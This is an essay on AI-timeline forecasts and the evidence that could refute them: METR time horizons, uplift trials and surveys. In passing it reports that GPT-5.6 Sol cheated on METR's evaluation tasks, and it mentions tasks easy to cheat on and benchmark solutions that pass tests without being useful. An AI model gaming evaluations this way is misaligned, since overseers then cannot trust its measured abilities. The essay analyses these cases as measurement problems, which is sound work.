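An outside evaluation supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR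 included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

If AI does take over a large share of research, the supply of talented people would no longer cap the search for better methods, which would weaken one of the limits behind "this decade or bust". That would make a short timeline more likely. It would also give Aschenbrenner a reason to postpone the deadline if 2034 came without AGI, since the slow period he predicted might not have started.

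His new forecast is harder to check than the old one because "three years of progress" needs a baseline, and the pace in 2023 was very different from that in 2026. The 2027 date remains the better test. The two-year scorecard promises to grade it by 1 January 2028, and to mark it wrong unless an AI system has clearly taken over a "meaningful" share of research engineering by then. In June 2026 its author had not yet decided what "meaningful" would mean and was asking readers for suggestions.

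## Agent time horizons: what would have counted as a stall

Aschenbrenner counted what companies put into their models, while AI 2027 relied more on what the models can do, measured by the length of the tasks that an AI agent can finish by itself. An agent is a model that works in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an essay critical of this measure, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Task length had grown at a fairly steady rate for six years, so forecasters could have said in advance how slow the growth would have to become to count as a stall.

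### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks test skills used in software engineering and research.

METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the paper, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

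AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon, often by a lot. After GPT-5's release, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gave METR's figures for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve through those two points drops to 20% at about 12.5 hours.

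A model with a two-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person two hours, so the horizon does not mean that the model could replace a person for that long. The model may finish such a task in minutes.

In the first results, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

### From a trend to a date

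Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, and the AI Futures Project later did the same for the Automated Coder (AC). The simplest version of the method uses the best model's current horizon, the time each doubling takes, and the horizon an AC would need. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by the current one.

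Suppose that today's best model has a horizon of one hour and an AC needs a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. The table shows how many months it would take to reach that horizon, or one of three work-years, at three doubling speeds.

| Time per doubling | Months to one work-year | Months to three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 44 | 50 |
| 5.5 months | 60 | 69 |
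| 7 months | 77 | 88 |

Tripling the required horizon adds 6 to 11 months, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 33 months or more. A condition for a stall should therefore give the doubling time priority over the required horizon.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed both numbers. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They said that METR's revised set of tasks showed faster growth, that the newest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and that the group had re-examined the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

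METR initially estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour, so the table applies to it almost exactly. Under Kokotajlo's old numbers, reaching the required horizon takes 69 months; under his new ones, it takes 44. About 19 months of that 25-month reduction come from faster doublings and 6 from the lower requirement. Counting 44 months from February 2026 leads to October 2029, more than a year after the median he published in the same update. The earlier median must come from growth that speeds up, which the group's full forecasting model allows for.

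### A required horizon that moves with the data

Kokotajlo had a sensible reason to lower the requirement. If a model with an 80% horizon of one hour already does more useful work than he expected, companies may be able to automate coding with shorter horizons than he had thought.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a more general argument for a lower requirement. People can rarely split a one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, among several workers, but they can usually split a month of work and always split projects that take years. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be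 a two-month task. Even so, reasonable requirements range from 80 hours to three work-years. That is a factor of 75, or about six doublings, which take two years at the fast pace and three and a half at the slow one.

Changing the requirement in April meant that Opus 4.6 counted twice. Its score supported a faster trend, and the impression it made led to a lower requirement. Counting it twice can be correct, but it weakens the test, because a forecaster who lowers the requirement whenever a model does well can keep the same forecast date even if the horizon grows more slowly than expected.

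A forecaster can protect the test by publishing the date under both the old requirement and the new one. Visitors to the AI Futures Project's website can work out both dates by entering their own numbers. The forecaster should also say what kind of disappointing result would raise the requirement again, which Kokotajlo did not do. One candidate already existed. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems graded by automatic tests. The software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed. If solutions that pass a benchmark are often less useful than they seem, an AC may need a longer horizon on that benchmark.

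By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had gone further, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One, they said, was that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. A slow doubling time still lengthens the forecast, but without an agreed horizon requirement nobody can say by how much.

### Doublings that get shorter

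The calculation so far assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. *AI 2027* also gave weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay on software engineering (SWE), explains why this might happen. A model that can keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes has no natural limit on the length of task it can finish, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last. The essay argues that AI has already passed this point on tasks whose results are easy to check.

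Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on, which add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. So the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The next table compares the months needed to reach 2,000 hours under the two assumptions.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
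|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 | 27 |
| One minute | 67 | 33 |
| One second | 91 | 36 |

If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time, a model that starts at one second reaches a target horizon almost four years later than a model that starts at one hour. The gap falls to nine months if each doubling is faster than the last, even though the first model's starting horizon is 3,600 times shorter.

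The pseudonymous writer titotal made this objection in a long 2025 critique of the AI 2027 timelines. Titotal argued that if a forecast hardly changes when the starting horizon falls so far, it comes mostly from the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than from the data.

Lifland replied that he had given superexponential growth a probability of only 45% in the original forecast. He conceded that anyone very confident it would not occur should think superhuman coders by the end of 2027 significantly less likely. He also defended publishing a flawed model, because doing so let people like titotal see the reasoning and criticize it. In May 2025 he had already responded to criticism by making some changes that lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly, and by adding an analysis of how much the assumption of superexponential growth mattered.

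Kokotajlo's answer to a similar question matters more for what would refute the forecast. He said the group had formed its views and written most of AI 2027 before METR published its graph, so the graph had not caused the forecast. That fairly answers the charge that AI 2027 extrapolated from a few points. But if the graph was not the reason for the forecast, a stall in the graph would not automatically remove the group's reasons for believing it.

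titotal's point is correct about the starting horizon, but two other numbers still matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months instead of 40. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, it takes 80. Evidence can bear on both numbers. After five doublings at the 10% rate, the doubling time should have fallen from 4 months to about 2.4, so a trend that held at 4 months through five doublings would count heavily against this version of the model.

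AI Futures Project kept the assumption as an adjustable setting when it rebuilt its forecasting model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, mainly for other reasons. One commenter noted that changing only this setting could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Another found that the date was 2042 if the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues named the dispute as the method's other main weakness.

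### The measurements in 2025

AI 2027 made a superexponential forecast that could be checked within months, with the best model's 80% horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the superexponential model and doubted that any model released that year would reach the forecast level.

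No model reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 289 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 173 minutes. A model that completes only half of five-hour tasks is far from completing 80% of four-hour ones. In February 2026, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was still about one hour. Reaching four hours would take two more doublings, which at Kokotajlo's revised pace would finish in October 2026, about ten months late.

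The 50% horizon fell short of some hopes as well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual.

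Five months later, METR revised its time horizon estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced or corrected tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals for the new estimates.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks | Interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
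| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. For all models since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

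The revision shows that a condition based on one model would have been fragile. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55%, or about two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Someone who had promised in August 2025 to lengthen their timelines if GPT-5 came in below three hours would have done so, then learned in January that the new estimate was above three hours. The shortfall against AI 2027's line was much larger than GPT-5's gain, and the revision did not remove it.

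### Whether the doublings are equal steps

A doubling is a useful unit only if it means roughly the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of length, much as METR had assumed. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

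This could explain some of the fast growth after 2024. GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at 5 or 6, so the models that followed had to pass through the easy range before they reached an hour. But it cannot explain all of the growth, because the horizon went from 60 minutes to 320 in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, in the range where Fithian found the steps to be harder.

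In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked for errors in the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people succeeded or when nobody did and staff estimated it. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

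This is a reason for forecasters to define a stall by the doubling time rather than by any particular horizon. The doubling time could still be biased. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would take a typical person longer than METR recorded, and the horizon would have grown faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

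### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published a prediction that others could score. The best model measured by then, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR's staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll with ten to twelve answers per question, their average probability was 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year and 29% that it would pass 32.

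Three weeks after Cotra's post, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, and by March its estimate was about 12 hours. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra wrote that it already looked much too conservative.

Cotra gave up the forecast before any measured horizon had passed 24 hours, because ten months remained and going from 12 hours to 24 takes only one doubling. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December, and with a doubling every four months it would reach almost 70. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

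Cotra's forecast was about 2026, not AGI, so a miss would not have committed her to changing her timelines. But it had most of what a refutation condition needs: a quantity, a date, a range, and METR to supply the result. Anyone with short timelines could have adopted her 20th percentile as a warning level and said how a horizon below 15 hours would change their forecast.

### When a test runs out of long tasks

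The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range, because METR had too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the others. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

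To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When few such tasks remain, the right-hand side of the curve depends on a handful of results, and solving one more task can move the horizon by many hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and that METR described one later result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

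A real stall could easily go unnoticed under these conditions, because chance differences on a few long tasks could make a new model look much better than its predecessor even if their true ability is the same. And if the last unsolved tasks are faulty, the published horizon will stop growing while the models continue to improve.

If time horizons double every four months rather than every seven, they are only 2.4 times as long after a year. If we compared single models with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the two trends would take almost three years to separate by more than the width of the interval. The actual comparison is more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks and much of the error cancels. But the estimate for every new model depends on the longest tasks, and there are too few of those for the errors to average out.

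In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks used to measure its time horizon. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lowest and highest figures are about four and a half doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the fast pace. The lowest is below Cotra's 20th percentile and the middle one is well above her 80th, so the same model could have confirmed a stall or ruled one out, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

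### Longer tasks, and tasks that are hard to check

METR responded by building new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

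The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder for work like choosing a research direction. If the horizon keeps doubling on checkable tasks but barely moves on the others, progress on abilities that AGI needs could stall without METR's original graph showing it.

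In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that company data already show something like this. He compared estimates based on METR's tasks with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He used Epoch AI's index of model abilities to extend METR's results, and estimated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. He put this at 133 times the figure for real research tasks at OpenAI, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times the figure for Google. When he compared estimates for the same models, the gaps fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied.

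A gap of this size is hard to dismiss, but the 80% figure probably exaggerates it. Real work includes tasks that nobody could finish as set, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, and Naam discusses this objection himself. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this shortens the 80% horizon by a further factor of more than five, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. OpenAI's own figures look less bleak near the 50% mark. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

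So even on real work, time horizons did not stall in 2026. But these figures suggest that benchmark horizons overstate the length of tasks that companies can safely hand over, and that forecasters should say which kind of task a condition refers to.

### Whether anyone named a failing value

None of these forecasters named a doubling time, or a horizon at a certain date, that would make them give up short timelines. Kokotajlo came close in spring 2025. When asked whether new results had changed his median, he said he would see what the summer looked like and then update again, and that it would become clear if the horizon trend was already accelerating. He gave a quantity and a rough date, but no threshold. Whether the trend looked faster would also have depended on when he checked, because the revised tasks made the recent trend look faster than it had in August.

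A slowdown would not necessarily have contradicted the forecasts of people with short timelines either. One writer who saw the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 as a sign of short timelines still expected the doubling time to return to about seven months by 2027, when companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, treat a shortfall from the scenario as slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they first put progress at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later raised to about 75%. A slower speed lengthens the forecast in proportion, but the paper does not give a speed at which the scenario would count as wrong.

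Kokotajlo's April numbers imply a condition, though he did not state it. His forecast required an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, starting from about one hour in February 2026. If the 80% horizon were still below four hours in February 2027, each doubling would have taken more than six months. To reach 2,000 hours by mid-2028, his median at the time, the remaining nine doublings would have to take less than eight weeks each. A forecaster could reasonably promise to move the date at least a year later after such a slow year.

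METR could check this condition with its existing tasks, because it would estimate the 80% horizon from the part of the curve around four hours, where it has many more tasks than at 16 hours and beyond. It would still have to decide beforehand how to score cheating.

The AI Futures Project has looked for better evidence than time horizons. In August it preferred a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers, and it added one based on revenue. It shortened its forecasts again in November. The biggest single reason given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was METR's estimate of how fast AI research at Anthropic was going, not a new time horizon.

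## Programmer speed-up: the measure the AI 2027 authors now prefer

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. At 2x, they finish the same work in half the time. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. Four months later it gave the most weight to uplift among software engineers at the leading AI companies, ahead of time horizons and revenue.

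The main reason was that people disagree less about how much uplift an Automated Coder (AC) needs to provide than about the time horizon it needs, for which reasonable guesses differ by a factor of 75. Uplift is closer to the definition of an AC. Suppose AI does a share f of the coding instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Uplift is then 1 / (1 − f), which is 2x when AI does half the work and 20x when it does 95%. At 20x, people do so little of the coding that a company could plausibly manage without them.

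Kokotajlo puts the AC at a 20x speed-up. The group's full forecasting model gives 32x in the median case, but he thinks this is a little high because the model leaves out companies' ability to use AI even for coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that 32x fitted the definition, arguing that managers might turn to AI instead of employees well before that point, or that the best programmers might pass 32x long before any manager made that switch.

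The group also expects uplift to grow at a steadier rate than the time horizon. Its forecast therefore depends less on the assumption, which titotal had criticized, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

### The three-parameter model

The simple version of the forecast needs the present uplift U, the uplift A that corresponds to an AC, and a doubling time d. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

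months to AC = d × log2((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Subtracting 1 from uplift makes the measure zero when AI gives no help. In the simplified case above, uplift minus 1 also equals f / (1 − f), the odds that AI does a given piece of the work. If those odds start at 1 and keep doubling, AI's share of the coding goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The full model uses a similar S-shaped curve, adjusted so that AI eventually does everything, which makes the last doublings before an AC faster.

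In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an AC at 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing these inputs changes the result, counting from August 2026.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
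| Present uplift is 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.7x | 4.76 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x and doubling takes 10 months | 8.89 | 89 | January 2034 |

Raising the required speed-up from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, so the reader's doubt about that requirement matters little. The doubling time and the present uplift matter much more. A present uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest value the evidence allows, would add almost two years. Small errors in the present uplift also matter far more near 1x. Lowering it from 2x to 1.9x delays the AC by less than a month, but lowering it from 1.14x to 1.04x delays the AC by nine months.

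Uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, and admit that they may still have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his uplift estimates. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence for those dates than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

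### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The most careful measurement of programmer speed-up came out in July 2025, and its result was evidence against short timelines. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

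Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They needed 19% more time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

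This is an uplift of about 0.84x. Kokotajlo's formula gives no date for an uplift below 1x, because uplift minus 1 is then negative, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects and the AI's unreliability.

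### Whether the slowdown should have lengthened timelines

Lifland told AXRP that in the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes AI software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Someone who expected that should also have expected AI to help good programmers at least a little by mid-2025, so the slowdown was evidence against the scenario's schedule.

The slowdown was only moderate evidence against short timelines, because people outside the short-timelines camp had not expected it either. METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. On average, the economists expected AI to cut working time by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. Suppose a slowdown had a 10% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. Someone who had given short timelines a 60% probability should then have lowered it to about 43%.

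Critics argued that the trial had tested beginners. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear pointed out that only one of the 16 developers had used Cursor for more than a week, and that this developer worked about 20% faster with AI. David Rein, one of the METR researchers, replied that 14 of the developers had at least ten hours' experience with language models. The two disagreed about whether using a chatbot teaches someone to use Cursor. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which makes a steep learning curve less convincing as an explanation.

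A participant who works on the software behind LessWrong raised another problem. This developer had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial rather than risk having to do them without AI. The developer also thought the models had improved a great deal since the trial began in February. Becker and colleagues had warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of programming or for later models.

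Lifland still took it seriously. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift", where "downlift" means the slowdown METR had measured. It does not say how much each contributed. Kokotajlo said that the trial had lengthened his timelines somewhat too. Neither had said beforehand that such a result would change his mind.

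*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), their next forecasting model, attributes its later date for full coding automation in significant part to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before then.

### Programmers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR 2026). Those ten took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These figures correspond to speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Kokotajlo's lower bound comes from the second.

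METR does not trust either figure. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" and says the true speed-up was probably larger.

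This kind of selection can hide a large uplift. In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR measures no uplift.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The differences are in the expected direction but modest, and no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers withheld.

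The refusals don't prove a large uplift, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. A trial of this kind works best while AI is of little use, because programmers will then agree to work without it for $50 an hour. It could have confirmed a stall in 2026 more easily than it could measure rapid growth.

### What staff say about themselves

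As trials have become harder to run, forecasters have relied more on surveys. Anthropic surveys its staff when it assesses new models. The median answer was 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4x for Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

Uplift minus 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project thought this was too fast to extrapolate, because Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's long-run trend implied. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had the impression that growth was slower.

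The surveys are not very comparable. Anthropic drew the first sample from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. According to METR (2026), the surveys for the next two major models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos Preview was a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat.

The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably exaggerate their speed-up, but argues that the doubling time is still right unless the exaggeration has grown. For instance, if people always triple the true gain, the real figures were 1.08x and 2x, and uplift minus 1 still doubled the same number of times. But the exaggeration may have grown, because as AI gets faster, people use it for more tasks that they would not have bothered to do by hand, and they may count all the time those tasks would have taken. If the 1.25x in September was accurate but the true figure in spring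 was 2x, uplift minus 1 doubled only twice, and the corrected doubling time is about six months.

Between February and April 2026, METR tried to separate the two effects by surveying 349 technical workers, most of them outside the AI companies. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. But METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven METR staff, using an AI judge to estimate how long their work would have taken without Claude Code.

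Survey respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Between the first two dates, uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from 2x to Kokotajlo's 20x would take 29 months. Their forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of more than 20 months, so the same rise would take over seven years. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so these numbers are weak, but they show how much the date depends on whose impressions a forecaster uses.

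Amodei gave a still lower estimate, telling Patel in February 2026 that coding models were providing a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. That is far below the 1.5x in AI 2027, if the two figures measure roughly the same thing. But the speed-up was growing fast, since a rise from 5% to at least 15% in six months means a doubling time of under four months. The AI Futures Project agrees that uplift has fallen further behind the scenario than other measures have. This is partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

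### Greenblatt's stated condition

Greenblatt came closer than anyone else to saying in advance how a measurement of uplift would change a forecast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he objected that Anthropic had not explained what its 4x meant. He proposed a strict definition, under which AI gives a 4x uplift if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI in exchange for having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

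By that standard, he guessed the true figure was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. The AI Futures Project later cited his private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. He wrote that his median for an AC would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years if he came to believe in a real 4x speed-up. He expected some people at Anthropic to lengthen their timelines if uplift turned out to be much lower than they thought, but he gave no low figure that would lengthen his own.

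Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa models a researcher's output as C^β × R^(1−β), where C is the amount of code, R is everything else the researcher produces, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If β is one half and C grows eightfold while R stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

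Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up routine code more than important code. It falls further, to about 2x, if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose (a rough figure from METR's first trial). Kwa's central guess is 2.5x, but others at METR disagree.

In the simplest version of Kwa's model, researchers produce eight times as much code per hour, while their total output rises 2.83x. Either number could be called "uplift", but Kokotajlo's formula gives an AC in seven months with 8x and in 17 months with 2.83x.

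### Who could judge the result

A forecaster who wanted to base a refutation condition on uplift would first have to choose one definition. The formula could then convert a low measurement into a new date. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a check for August 2027, though he did not propose one. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, uplift will have reached about 6.3x by then. If it doubles every ten months, uplift will have reached only 3.3x, and the projected date for the AC moves from May 2028 to February 2030. A forecaster could promise to add 21 months to their timeline if uplift is no higher than 3.3x in August 2027.

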